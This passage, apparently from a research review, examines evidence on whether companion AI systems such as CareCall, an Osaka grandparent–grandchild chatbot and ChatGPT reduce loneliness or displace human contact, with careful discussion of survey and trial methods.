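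### What the Guangzhou survey found

Chen and colleagues surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over between March and May 2026. They recruited participants through six community health centres and the neighbourhoods the centres served, so the sample does not represent the city. Respondents were 71 on average, eleven years younger than the Tokyo participants. Most had a partner, and only 16% lived alone.

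The survey counted 168 people (39%) as companionship users because they had used a conversational AI in the previous three months for company, to share everyday experiences, to express feelings or to seek reassurance. Most used Doubao, a general-purpose Chinese chatbot. People who used AI only to look things up or to help with writing counted as non-users.

Companionship users had fewer human ties than non-users but were less lonely. A third of them scored below 12, the threshold for isolation, on the LSNS-6, compared with 17% of non-users. They averaged 5.0 on the three-question loneliness scale, which runs from 3 to 9, and non-users averaged 5.9.

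Chen and colleagues then adjusted for age, education, health, recent bereavement, confidence with smartphones and other circumstances. They let the gap between users and non-users vary with human ties and calculated it at the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of LSNS-6 scores.

| LSNS-6 score | Predicted loneliness, non-users | Predicted loneliness, users | Gap (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
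| 12 | 6.67 | 5.06 | −1.61 (−1.93 to −1.29) |
| 16 | 6.01 | 4.87 | −1.14 (−1.43 to −0.86) |
| 20 | 5.35 | 4.68 | −0.67 (−1.04 to −0.31) |

These gaps come from two numbers. At the average LSNS-6 score of 15.7, users were 1.175 points less lonely. The interaction coefficient, 0.587, is the amount by which the gap shrinks for every five additional points of human connection:

gap = −1.175 + 0.587 × (LSNS-6 score − 15.7) ÷ 5

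A score of 12 is 3.7 points below the average, or −0.74 in units of five points. Multiplying −0.74 by 0.587 gives −0.43, and adding that to −1.175 gives −1.61, as in the table.

The 82-year-old woman whose only ties are a daughter and a son scored 6. The formula gives a gap of −2.3 for her, more than a third of the scale. But few respondents scored that low, so this estimate depends heavily on assuming the relationship is a straight line. The same line implies that AI users who score above about 26 are lonelier than comparable non-users, which the survey does not establish either.

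In the predicted scores, non-users with more human ties were clearly less lonely, but users with a ties score of 20 were only slightly less lonely than users with a score of 12. This fits compensation, but it also fits the less welcome possibility that relief from loneliness weakens the urge to seek people out.

### Emotional dependence

The researchers also measured emotional dependence among the 168 users, who rated four statements from 1 to 5, including "I find it difficult to stop or limit my conversations with AI". The average score was 2.7. Each additional point of dependence was associated with a loneliness score 0.75 points higher (95% CI 0.49 to 1.01), after adjustment for how often people used AI and how many human ties they had.

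People who used AI for company tended to be less lonely than non-users, but among users, those who depended on it more tended to be lonelier. A user who scored 4 for dependence and was otherwise average would have a predicted loneliness score of about 6.0, roughly the same as the average non-user.

Frequency of use had no clear relationship with loneliness once the model accounted for dependence. If that holds up, a company cannot identify struggling users just by counting their conversations. Someone who chats every morning and then forgets about it may be doing better than someone who talks less often but panics during an outage.

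The dependence questions are new, and nobody has validated them in older people. One is about whether respondents rely on AI to calm down when upset. People who are often upset have more opportunities to do that, so the score may partly reflect general distress.

### Why the survey cannot show direction

Chen and colleagues asked about AI use and loneliness at the same time, so their results cannot show which came first. A widower may have become less lonely because he began talking to Doubao. Or he may have been a cheerful, curious man who was never very lonely and tries new things. Or his granddaughter may have installed the app and visited every Sunday since, and her visits may have made him less lonely.

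Statistical adjustment helps only with differences the researchers measured. Users were more educated and more confident with smartphones than non-users, and the analysis adjusts for both. The researchers had no data on how lonely people were before they tried AI, why they tried it or how good their relationships were. People who stopped using AI more than three months earlier because it made them feel worse would count as non-users, which would make AI look better than it is.

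Bias could run in the other direction too: if lonely people seek out chatbots, the survey will understate any benefit.

At average connectedness, AI users were 1.2 points less lonely than non-users, while people bereaved in the past year were only 0.9 points lonelier than others. More than a third of the users talked to AI less than once a week. An occasional chat with an app is unlikely to affect loneliness more than a recent death, so the gap between users and non-users is probably due in large part to the kind of person who takes up AI.

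The dependence result has the same problem. Loneliness may lead people to rely on AI, reliance may lead them to neglect friends, or an unhappy marriage may cause both. The survey did not follow changes in human contact, so it cannot show whether AI replaced any of it. Even users' lower LSNS-6 scores could mean either that people with few ties turn to AI or that using AI leads people to let their ties lapse.

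The Tokyo and Guangzhou results agree on one point, that people with less human contact seem to gain more from artificial companionship. Both findings are weak, for partly different reasons, but the idea is plausible enough to affect design. If it is true, a machine that limited its company to force people out of the house would deprive those who benefit from it most.

### Why the reviews disagree

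Reviews that pool studies of older people seem to conflict. Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*, included only randomised trials and found no significant effect on loneliness. Satake, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety*, compared people before and after using such systems and found a small to moderate improvement. *Wired for companionship*, a meta-analysis of social robots, also reports a significant reduction in loneliness.

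| Review | Studies pooled for loneliness | Comparison | Result, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gou and colleagues | 3 trials, 190 people | Users against controls, at the end | 0.67 lower (2.57 lower to 1.23 higher) |
| Satake and colleagues | 10 studies | The same users, before and after | Fell by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52) |
| *Wired for companionship* | 19 studies, 1,083 people | Studies with and without control groups | Significant fall |

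Gou and colleagues' result is null only in the sense that it is extremely uncertain. Converted to the UCLA scale using the Tokyo trial's standard deviation of roughly 10 points, their estimate is about 7 points less loneliness, with an interval from 26 points less to 12 points more. That range includes a very large benefit, a serious harm and the modest benefit found in Tokyo. Gou and colleagues suggest that conversation with AI may be insufficient to reduce loneliness, but the interval is too wide to support that conclusion.

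The interval is so wide partly because there were only three trials and they disagreed. Gou and colleagues used the Hartung–Knapp adjustment, a cautious method that allows for the difficulty of estimating the variation between studies from so few. With three studies, it multiplies the standard error by 4.3 instead of the usual 1.96. Using 1.96 with the same standard error would give a much narrower interval, from about −1.5 to 0.2, that still includes zero.

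The three trials also tested very different things. The largest, in Taiwan, offered people with mild dementia weekly group sessions with PARO, a robot seal that does not talk. An American trial gave 50 people routines on a voice assistant for twelve weeks. The third placed a robot in British care homes for two weeks. Even a precise average of their results would be hard to apply to an 82-year-old with a talking robot in her kitchen.

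Satake and colleagues got a narrower interval from more studies, but they had to leave out control groups because too few studies had usable ones. Their figure therefore includes any improvement that would have happened without the machine. They also included only studies of people without cognitive impairment and of systems that operate by themselves, which would exclude BOCCO emo because it has human operators.

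The size of the effect in the Tokyo trial depends heavily on how it is calculated. Satake and colleagues divide the average change by the standard deviation of the changes. By that measure, the robot group improved by 0.59 and the control group, which had no robot, by 0.13. Comparing the two groups' final scores, as Gou and colleagues do, would give an effect of only 0.14, because the robot group started lonelier and finished only 1.5 points below the controls.

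*Wired for companionship*, though, found larger effects in studies with control groups than in those without, so missing control groups do not fully explain the effects. It also found larger reductions in loneliness among people in institutions than among those living independently, so robots sold for home use may help less.

That difference may help explain why the effect in Tokyo was smaller than in an earlier trial of PARO in a care facility. Murayama and Takase suggest either that Japanese people tend to suppress negative feelings such as loneliness, or that people at home lead more varied lives than care-home residents. The second explanation is more convincing, because *Wired for companionship* found stronger effects in Japan than in the United States.

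These averages mostly describe older technology. Only one of the 17 studies that Satake and colleagues reviewed used a large language model, the kind of system behind current chatbots. In *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness*, Zhang and Qin (2026) covered 32 studies published since 2020 and still found the work on generative AI newer and less mature than the work on voice assistants and robots. A modern companion AI may hold a much better conversation than most of the machines in these reviews, which could make it more comforting but also more likely to replace a phone call.

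The reviews contain almost no evidence on that last possibility. None of the 17 studies in the review by Satake and colleagues used a validated measure of social isolation, so they cannot show whether people who felt less lonely also saw less of their families.

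## A chatbot that passes news between grandparents and grandchildren

A companion AI can keep an older person company and still turn her attention toward her family by talking with her about them. *Dialogue Agents that Share Family Information to Strengthen Grandparent–Grandchild Relationships* (Mitsuno, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot from the University of Osaka that chats separately with a grandparent and a grandchild and mentions to each what the other has been doing. It isn't designed to tell them to call or meet.

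### How the chatbot passes on news

The chatbot runs on LINE, Japan's most popular messaging app. It sends each person about five questions a day, timed to when they usually wake and go to bed. Half an hour after waking, it asks about sleep. Later it asks about lunch, where the person is, how the day went and what they have planned for tomorrow. Sometimes it replaces one of these with a question about their tastes, such as their favourite season. It saves the answers in a database.

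In one exchange from the experiment, the chatbot asked an older participant where they were, and the participant said they were at home cleaning the shoe rack. The chatbot said the participant's grandchild had also spent time at home the other day, and that home sounded comfortable. The participant agreed, adding that it was cool indoors, and the chatbot ended with a remark about hot days.

To write that middle message, the software looks for something the grandchild has said on the same topic. It uses a match 40% of the time, or 80% for questions about tastes. Otherwise it refers to something the user said before, comments on a food or place it recognises, or has a language model write a reply. Participants received about 12 pieces of news in ten days.

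Each exchange takes about a minute. After its final reply, the chatbot answers further messages only with stock phrases and stickers, which firmly limits how much company it offers. ElliQ's maker also promises a limit but does not publish it.

Relatives could also send messages through BOCCO emo in Tokyo, but they had to write them. A grandchild who uses the Osaka chatbot only has to answer its questions. That is easier for a busy student, but his grandmother then hears remarks he did not address to her.

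### What ten days of news changed

Mitsuno and colleagues recruited 52 pairs who lived apart. The grandparents were 77 on average and the grandchildren 22. Half the pairs used the chatbot described above, and half used a version that asked the same questions but never mentioned the other person. The paper does not state that the researchers assigned pairs at random. Grandparents had to own a smartphone and use LINE, but they did not have to be lonely or live alone.

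The researchers expected the news to make both generations more willing to talk to the chatbot, strengthen their connection and improve their mental health. The table gives the main results for grandparents.

| Outcome for grandparents | With news | Without news | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote that the connection had improved | 14 of 26 | 4 of 26 | Significant (p = 0.01) |
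| Change in closeness score | – | – | Not significant (p = 0.46) |
| Intention to keep using the chatbot | 3.75 | 3.43 | Not significant (p = 0.51) |
| Median time to reply | 34 minutes | 49 minutes | Not significant (p = 0.24) |
| Median number of reminders | 0 | 1 | Significant (p = 0.01) |
| Change in anxiety score | – | – | Not significant (p = 0.79) |
| Wrote that their mental state had improved | 17 of 26 | 17 of 26 | None |

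The strongest result for connection came from written answers, which coders classified without knowing who had received news. Among grandchildren, 16 of 26 described an improvement with news, compared with 6 of 26 without it. Grandparents responded similarly. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), was 0.42 for grandparents and 0.40 for grandchildren. One grandparent wrote, "It made me want to see them."

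The closeness scores do not support this. Participants rated their closeness on a scale that shows pairs of circles overlapping to different degrees, and the news made no significant difference in either generation. But the researchers excluded 23 of the 52 grandparents from this analysis because they failed an attention check that told them to select a particular answer. With the remaining 29, the test could reliably detect only a very large difference, of about one standard deviation.

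The written answers include those from the 23 people who failed the check, and the wording of the question is another weakness. The researchers asked how the connection had changed through using the chatbot, which was easier to answer for someone who had received a dozen pieces of news about a grandson than for someone who had talked only about her own day. The answers are therefore better evidence that people noticed and liked the news than that their relationships grew closer.

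Anxiety fell in both generations, whether or not the chatbot passed on news. The effect size, η², was 0.28 for grandparents, which is large by convention, and 0.11 for grandchildren. Every participant had a chatbot, so the fall could be due to the daily conversations, the passage of time or familiarity with the questionnaire. Depression did not change significantly.

Most of the hypotheses failed or were only partly supported. News did not improve mental health more than ordinary chat did. It also did not make grandchildren more willing to engage with the chatbot. Mitsuno and colleagues suggest this may be because grandchildren are less interested in a grandmother's meals and bedtimes than she is in theirs. The only sign that news made grandparents more willing to engage was that they needed fewer of the reminders the chatbot sent after six hours without a reply.

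The researchers did not count calls, messages or visits between the two generations. A grandmother who felt closer to her grandson may have phoned him more often, or less often because she already knew how he was. In a longer trial, researchers could ask both members of each pair how often they had spoken and compare their answers.

### Giving people a reason to talk

Suppose the 82-year-old woman has a grandson in another city. If her companion AI mentions that he studied in a café with a friend, she has something to ask him about, whereas if it only suggests ringing him, she still has to think of something to say. She can also ignore the news without having to refuse a suggestion.

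The Osaka chatbot also gives grandchildren news of their grandparents, so a grandson may call his grandmother. If a companion AI only suggests that she contact him, she has to make the effort, even if he was the one who stopped calling.

But news can also replace a call. A grandmother who used to ring on Sundays to find out how her grandson was may no longer need to. A company would also have a commercial reason to pass on news. The researchers wanted it to make people answer the chatbot more readily, and grandparents apparently did, so an app could use updates about grandchildren mainly to keep grandparents coming back.

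One remedy would be for the chatbot to leave out the best part of the news. It could mention that the grandson has finished his exams but let him say how they went. Researchers could test this by comparing how many calls follow full and partial reports.

### Consent, embarrassment and surveillance

Participants who received news had agreed beforehand that the chatbot might share parts of their conversations. But people cannot foresee everything they will say over ten days, let alone several years. A student who tells the chatbot at noon that he has just woken up may not want his grandmother to know. She may not want him to hear that she skipped lunch, especially if he would tell her daughter. The chatbot imitates texting with a friend, which makes such slips more likely.

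Mitsuno and colleagues recommend that, if conversations become more personal, users be given detailed control over what the system shares. The simplest way would be for the system to ask each time, "Shall I tell your grandson about the shoe rack?" This would make the exchange longer and less spontaneous, but the grandmother would have chosen to send the news. Consent given only once also depends on users remembering that they gave it, which is a particular problem for people with dementia.

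Even trivial facts can enable surveillance. A daughter who receives her mother's bedtimes, meals and whereabouts can monitor her without asking how she is. Du, Amirhajlou and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Companionship*, discuss a similar risk with robotic pets that relatives could speak through or move remotely. They recommend that such a device show who is connected and let its owner mute or disconnect them. They also point out that families have tensions and obligations, so more contact is not always welcome. A woman whose son keeps pressing her to sell her house, for example, may want to hear from him less.

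Du and colleagues interviewed six Germans aged 63 to 77, who liked the idea of the pet but did not want it to become an excuse for fewer calls or visits. None of them tried a robot, and five of the six were married, so their views may not represent those of people who live alone.

The Osaka design does not help someone without a willing relative. Every grandparent in the experiment had a grandchild who agreed to answer several questions a day, so the pairs were probably already on good terms. A friend or neighbour could take the grandchild's place, but the most isolated people may not have one either.

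### Video calls on an Amazon Echo

The study that gave Richard his Amazon Echo, *Reducing Loneliness and Improving Social Support among Older Adults* (Jones, Yan and colleagues, 2024), was more direct, because its instructions included calling people the participants already knew. The participants were recruited from independent living facilities and were 77 years old on average. They agreed to spend at least half an hour a day with the device and received a schedule of morning, afternoon and evening activities, which also included greetings, music, jokes, riddles and meditation.

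A schedule like this puts some pressure on people to call, but they accepted it when they joined the study, just as ElliQ's users agree to their goals in advance.

The average answer on the UCLA Loneliness Scale fell from 1.85 to 1.65, equivalent to a fall from 37 to 33 on the usual range of 20 to 80. This is about the same as in the robot group in Tokyo. Loneliness fell by about 8 points among the 16 people whose Echo had a screen and by about 3 among the 18 with an audio-only device. Combining the two groups gives an overall fall of about 5 points instead of 4, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. Perceived social support also rose more among people with a screen.

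Seeing relatives' faces could explain the advantage of a screen. Bennett reports that when Richard rang his niece, she was at work on her combine harvester and he could watch her riding through the fields. But the most common activity in the study by Jones and colleagues was playing music, and they do not report how many calls people made or whether those who called more became less lonely. Their software put calls in a separate category, so they may have the data to find out.

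The difference could also come from the facilities, because everyone in the same facility received the same type of Echo, and no group went without a device. An earlier study, *Reducing Loneliness Among Aging Adults* (Jones, Hanus and colleagues, 2021), gave Echos to 16 people aged 75 or over for eight weeks. According to the editorial *Technological innovations to address social isolation and loneliness in older adults*, loneliness fell in the first four weeks, and friendly greetings to the device predicted the improvement. Some of the benefit in the later study may likewise have come from talking to Alexa rather than from calling relatives.

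### CareCall and the workers behind it

Richard had a niece to ring, but some people have no family to call. CareCall, a service from the South Korean internet company Naver, can help them because it connects them to public workers. Naver built it after South Korea passed a law on preventing lonely deaths. According to *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Deploying Conversational AI* (Jo, Epstein and colleagues, 2023), a language model phones the person once or twice a week and chats for two or three minutes. Software then rates the person's meals, sleep, health, outings and exercise as positive, negative or unknown, and flags symptoms such as chest pain. A worker sees the results on a dashboard, can listen to the recording, and rings the person if something seems wrong.

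In most areas, officials also get in touch after several unanswered calls in a row, according to *Understanding the Impact of Long-Term Memory on Self-Disclosure* (Jo, Jeong and colleagues, 2024). CareCall can therefore lead to human contact even if the user never acts on a suggestion or asks for help.

The AI itself can do very little. Naver trained it not to make promises such as "I'll call your daughter", because it cannot keep them. During development, it kept inviting people with no weekend plans to go hiking or to karaoke with it. One worker described a user who told the AI they were ill and short of money and asked to talk to someone who could help. The AI could only suggest seeing a doctor.

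The value of the service then depends on what the workers have the power to do, because telling a lonely person to seek help achieves little if nobody can provide it. In some places, welfare officers learned from the calls that people needed food and enrolled them in a free lunch programme. In Seoul, part-time workers hired by the city to monitor the calls heard requests for meals and for someone to accompany users to the doctor, but could only pass them on.

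The interviews in Seoul also raise the possibility that the AI could replace human contact, although the users were in their fifties and sixties. One said that friends who called might suggest dinner, which was hard to refuse when depressed, whereas the AI made no such demands. Another preferred the AI's calls to those of public health officers, who asked one or two questions and hung up. The AI may have been a relief for these people, or it may have made it easier for them to withdraw. The city kept its existing human check-up calls during the pilot, so the interviews do not show what would happen if the city cut those calls.

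Jo and colleagues also warn that relatives may visit less if they believe an AI is monitoring the older person. *Voice-Based Remote Care Program for Vulnerable Older Adults in a Rural Community* offers indirect evidence from a Korean pilot of smart speakers and automated calls, in which caregivers came to feel less like the older person's only source of support. That could be a healthy relief or a first step toward doing less. The pilot also had no control group, so it can't establish whether the program caused the change.

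In 2022 Naver gave CareCall a memory for five topics: health, meals, sleep, places visited and pets. Jo and colleagues (2024) compared 1,252 calls from 66 users with this feature and 81 without it. Users gave details about their health in 59% of calls with memory and 27% of calls without it, and expressed appreciation in 88% and 50% respectively. The calls took place at different times of year and the groups were not randomised, so memory may not explain the whole difference. Some people found the memory feature intrusive. One man avoided questions about his medication by saying he was all right.

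The memory also made the AI a stronger rival to people. One woman felt that it cared more than humans do, and pointed out that even family cannot remember everything. A man with few people around him put off errands to avoid missing his Tuesday call. Naver could add friends and relatives to the five topics. The AI could then ask questions such as "How was your sister's visit?", which would show interest in the user's other relationships without telling her to do anything.

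In *Who is left behind?*, Choi, Khor and colleagues (2026) followed 2,990 people in rural Jeongeup, aged 78 on average, who had agreed to receive calls from CareCall. Over three months, 11% never answered. People with lower incomes or more difficulty with everyday activities were more likely never to answer, so a service that relies on the calls alone will miss some of those who most need help.

People who lived alone or had more symptoms of depression answered more often, which fits the idea that the AI compensates for missing company. Contrary to that idea, how often people had contact with family and friends made no clear difference.

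CareCall may also help with depression. *Beneficial effect of artificial intelligence care call on memory and depression* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports on 80 people with dementia who received 63 calls over 31 weeks. Their median depression score fell from 8.5 to 6.0 on a scale of 0 to 15. But the study had no control group and did not measure loneliness or human contact, and the research team included Naver staff.

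### Should the companion be temporary?

*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) makes a more radical proposal, that a companion AI should prepare people for human relationships and then end. The proposal is based on posts from five Reddit forums about AI companions. People who had chosen to leave their companion seemed to cope better than those who lost it through a software update or a shutdown.

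The mock-ups show the companion as a cloud, because clouds form and then disperse. When a user makes progress, for example by contacting a friend despite social anxiety, the app invites her to consider ending her relationship with the companion. In another version, the companion itself proposes ending the relationship to prevent over-reliance. The app then reviews what she has achieved, such as conversations she started and friendships she kept up.

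This plan assumes that the user mainly lacks confidence or practice. That may be true of a shy student, but a woman of 85 may have been good at friendship all her life. She may be isolated because her friends have died, she can no longer drive and she struggles to hear on the phone. Rehearsing conversations with a cloud solves none of these problems, and losing the cloud would be another loss for her.

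Linking the ending to progress also creates an incentive to avoid the human contact the app is supposed to encourage. If ringing an old friend prompts the app to suggest a farewell, a user who enjoys its company has a reason not to ring, or not to mention it.

A temporary companion could still suit some 85-year-olds. Someone who has just moved to a new town or is recovering from a broken hip may want company for six months, and could agree on a review date at the start. The finding about endings also applies at any age, since companies close and funding runs out. Users should know in advance that a service is ending and have a chance to say goodbye.

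For someone whose circumstances are unlikely to improve, it makes more sense to limit the time spent with the companion each day than the number of months it is used. The Osaka chatbot takes about five minutes a day and CareCall a few minutes a week, so either could continue for years and still leave plenty of time for visitors.

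## Studies of whether AI use replaces time with people

Limiting the time a companion AI spends with its user makes most sense if the user would otherwise spend that time with people. The main studies of whether AI use replaces time with people involve students and working-age adults, not older people who live alone. They also test two different claims: that people who use AI see less of others, and that they are worse off as a result. The first can be true without the second, because replacing time with a friend does harm only if that time would have done the user more good.

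### A stranger or a supportive chatbot

Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, studied 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, some texted a randomly chosen fellow first-year every day, others texted a chatbot called Sam, and the rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

The researchers tried to make the chatbot, Sam, an ideal friend. In *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*, Li tells interviewer Hepburn that Sam listened, validated feelings, asked follow-up questions and remembered what students had told it days earlier.

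Only the students who texted a peer became significantly less lonely. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, compared with about 2% among those who texted Sam or kept a journal, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. A student who started at 40 on the 20-item UCLA Loneliness Scale would have ended at about 36 after texting a peer and 39 after texting Sam.

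UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal, but this did not lead to less loneliness after two weeks. A study that only asked students how they felt immediately after a chat would have made Sam look much more successful.

Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of sympathetic replies cannot explain the result. Li suggests that students needed to give support as well as receive it. They showed much less empathy toward Sam than toward a peer. A peer could also help a student make other friends, for example by inviting them to a game night. When the researchers left the chat rooms open for another week, 33% of the human pairs kept talking, compared with 14% of the students who had Sam.

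The human partners had some advantages that strangers usually lack. They attended the same university and were going through the same upheaval, and *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) notes that they met briefly in person before they started texting. Most students were not very lonely to begin with, which left little room for Sam to help.

Students who texted Sam were no lonelier at the end than those who kept a journal, so the experiment does not show that Sam replaced human contact. It shows what a student might lose if a chatbot took the place of a peer.

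### Two weeks without ChatGPT

Taking AI away from people who already use it tests more directly whether AI use replaces time with people. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 625 American ChatGPT users agreed to give up AI assistants, half for fourteen days and half for one day. A browser extension blocked the main services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

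These people were not using ChatGPT as a companion. About 84% used it most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection. If AI displaced human contact in this group, it probably did so by answering questions they would otherwise have asked other people.

The table shows how much more the fourteen-day group changed than the one-day group, in standard deviations.

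| Outcome | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 | 0.03 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the end | −0.16 | 0.02 |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 | 0.02 |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.02 |
| Daily number of people they interacted with | +0.15 | 0.007 |
| Daily time spent socialising | +0.13 | 0.08 |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | 0.58 |

People who gave up AI for longer met more people and became slightly less lonely. It is less clear whether they spent more time socialising. According to the paper's abstract, that time rose significantly, but the average difference between the two groups could be due to chance. The gap between them did grow significantly over the fortnight.

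The effect on loneliness is very small. If the groups had started out equally lonely, a random person from the fourteen-day group would have been less lonely than a random person from the one-day group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if giving up AI had no effect. If the standard deviation were 10 points, as in the Tokyo trial, the difference would be one point on the 20-item UCLA scale, a third of the robot's effect in that trial. Giving up AI had no significant effect on participants' emotional state or broader well-being.

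Participants' accounts suggest that AI use had replaced some contact with people for some of them. In about 8% of responses from the fourteen-day group, participants described turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. Another 9% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions. Overall, 42% described better social interactions, but about as many noticed little or no change.

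There are several reasons for caution. Participants knew how long they were giving up AI for, and people who expect a digital detox to improve their social lives may arrange to see friends or rate their lives more favourably. The researchers gave the comparison group a one-day break partly to reduce this problem. Dropout was also uneven, as 26% of the one-day group did not complete the final survey, compared with 14% of the fourteen-day group. Everyone had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so the study probably excluded the people most attached to it.

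The follow-up results are encouraging but hard to explain. Two weeks after the experiment, the fourteen-day group said they were still using AI less, but the usage data that some of them shared did not show a significant difference. They may have kept habits they formed during the break, such as asking a colleague first. The estimated reduction in loneliness was larger at follow-up, but it comes from a different analysis of the 442 people who answered the follow-up survey, so it doesn't show that the benefit grew.

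The amount of time people spent with AI each day made no difference to its effect on loneliness, but people who had held an account for longer benefited more. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time. If so, trials in which people use a companion AI for a few weeks may miss any replacement of time with people that takes years to develop.

### A year with Character.AI

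Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters, including friends, mentors and romantic partners. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those 439 were 29 years old on average.

The researchers propose that AI use lowers well-being by reducing human contact. People who use the chatbots intensively at the start tend to keep doing so, spend less time with others in person, and end up with lower well-being as a result. The second survey gave an estimate for each of the last two steps:

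- People whose use was one standard deviation higher spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person.
- People who spent one standard deviation more time with others had well-being about 0.15 standard deviations higher.

The effect of use on well-being through human contact is the product of the two, −0.17 × 0.15 ≈ −0.03, which the paper gives as −0.02 before further rounding. The well-being score was an average of six answers on a seven-point scale, so the effect is less than a twentieth of a point, too small for a user to notice.

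The larger problem is that, although the study lasted a year, the researchers asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, when they also measured current AI use and well-being. They therefore cannot tell whether participants' contact with other people fell after their AI use rose, or whether it fell at all.

Suppose a man loses his job between the surveys. He is unhappy about being out of work and no longer sees his colleagues, so he spends his evenings on Character.AI. In the second survey he reports heavy use, little human contact and low well-being. His answers fit the proposed path, even though the chatbot caused neither his isolation nor his unhappiness and may even have helped him. The analysis adjusted for age, gender, relationship status and how long people had used the service, but none of these would account for his job loss.

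Well-being could also affect contact, since a depressed person may withdraw from friends and find a chatbot easier to talk to. Three of the six well-being questions were about loneliness, belonging and support from others, so some correlation between the score and human contact is almost guaranteed.

The one part of the study with a clear time order offers little support for direct harm. Chatbot use in the first survey did not predict well-being a year later once the researchers accounted for earlier well-being and current use. They also replaced current use with a simulated mixture of earlier and current use. The association between use and well-being stayed negative but weakened as they gave earlier use more weight. That could mean that recent use does the most harm, or that people who have recently become unhappy use the chatbots more.

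404 Media describes another study from Li's laboratory that surveyed more than 2,000 people every three months for a year. Increases in chatbot use predicted slightly more emotional isolation later, and increases in emotional isolation predicted slightly more chatbot use. Dunigan Folk, one of its authors, cautioned against calling this a spiral, since other changes in people's lives could drive both. The study is still better evidence of harm than the Character.AI study because it establishes which change came first.

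### Two trials of adding a chatbot

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) tested whether using a companion chatbot makes people lonelier, as would be expected if chatbots quickly displaced human relationships. The study included 183 American adults, aged 34 on average. For 21 days, half chatted for at least ten minutes a day with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, while the others played word games such as Wordle.

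The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. However, with 155 people completing it, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, over four times the effect that giving up ChatGPT had on loneliness. Given these results, rapid, serious harm is unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a small effect.

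The Replika group reported a stronger desire for company than the group playing word games after one week and after two, but not after three. Both times, the Replika group averaged about 1.9 on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with about 1.5 for the word-game group. This desire might lead people to call a friend. But because the questions asked whether people wanted or needed someone to talk to "right now", the higher scores could also mean that Replika left them wanting more company than it provided.

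*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They asked 981 adults, aged 40 on average, to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

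Across all the groups, both loneliness and time with other people fell slightly. But every participant used ChatGPT, so the researchers could not separate its effect from that of holidays or the season.

People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. This is the trial's most worrying result, but the researchers did not randomise how long people used ChatGPT. Someone having a bad month might both talk to ChatGPT more and see friends less.

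The random assignments provide better evidence about the effects of design. People assigned to the expressive voice used the AI for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those assigned to text, so the more engaging voice increased use. Among people who used the AI for the same amount of time, those with either voice were slightly less lonely than those with text, but this advantage faded with heavier use. This comparison is not fully randomised, because the voice affected how long people used the AI.

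Neither trial provides much evidence about heavy use. Participants in the trial by Fang and colleagues averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and nobody averaged more than 28. Five minutes with a chatbot hardly prevents anyone from seeing a friend, but the hour or more a day that one ElliQ owner spent with her robot might.

The studies of students and general users suggest that AI can replace some human contact, and that the average effect on loneliness over a few weeks is probably small. The strongest evidence comes from people who gave up an assistant they used mainly for practical tasks, and the evidence on companion chatbots is weaker.

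### When there is nobody to turn to

Removing AI can increase human contact only if the user has someone to contact. Participants in the deactivation experiment could ask colleagues, friends and relatives for help. Without her companion AI, the 82-year-old woman might ring her daughter more often, or she might sit in silence. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher on the student study, says in the UBC article that students have many opportunities to meet people, so AI companions could still be valuable to more isolated people, such as older adults.

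Julia Freeland Fisher, in *The human advantage we're not leveraging*, also points out that the human partners in the student study helped partly because the researchers found them and required them to show up. Life rarely provides that, and a chatbot that tells an isolated woman to talk to someone doesn't provide it either. The finding that people work better than chatbots is therefore a stronger argument for sending her a person than for having her AI suggest that she find one.

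However, losing contact with people because an AI provides practical help could matter more in old age. An older woman may see her neighbour mainly because she needs help reading letters from the council, or ring her grandson because she cannot get the television to work. Once he has solved the problem, they talk about his exams. A companion AI that explains the letter and fixes the television removes both reasons for contact, even if she doesn't use it for company. For someone with few contacts, one such call a week could be a large share of all their contact with people.

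A companion AI may reduce older people's contact with others by answering their practical questions, a different concern from the usual one about people falling in love with chatbots. Limiting conversation with the AI wouldn't address this, because the AI could still replace the requests for help that keep users in touch with people. Making the AI less helpful would be a poor solution, because many older people value not having to ask others for help. When a user has trouble with her television, the AI could instead mention that her grandson set it up last time and let her choose whom to ask.

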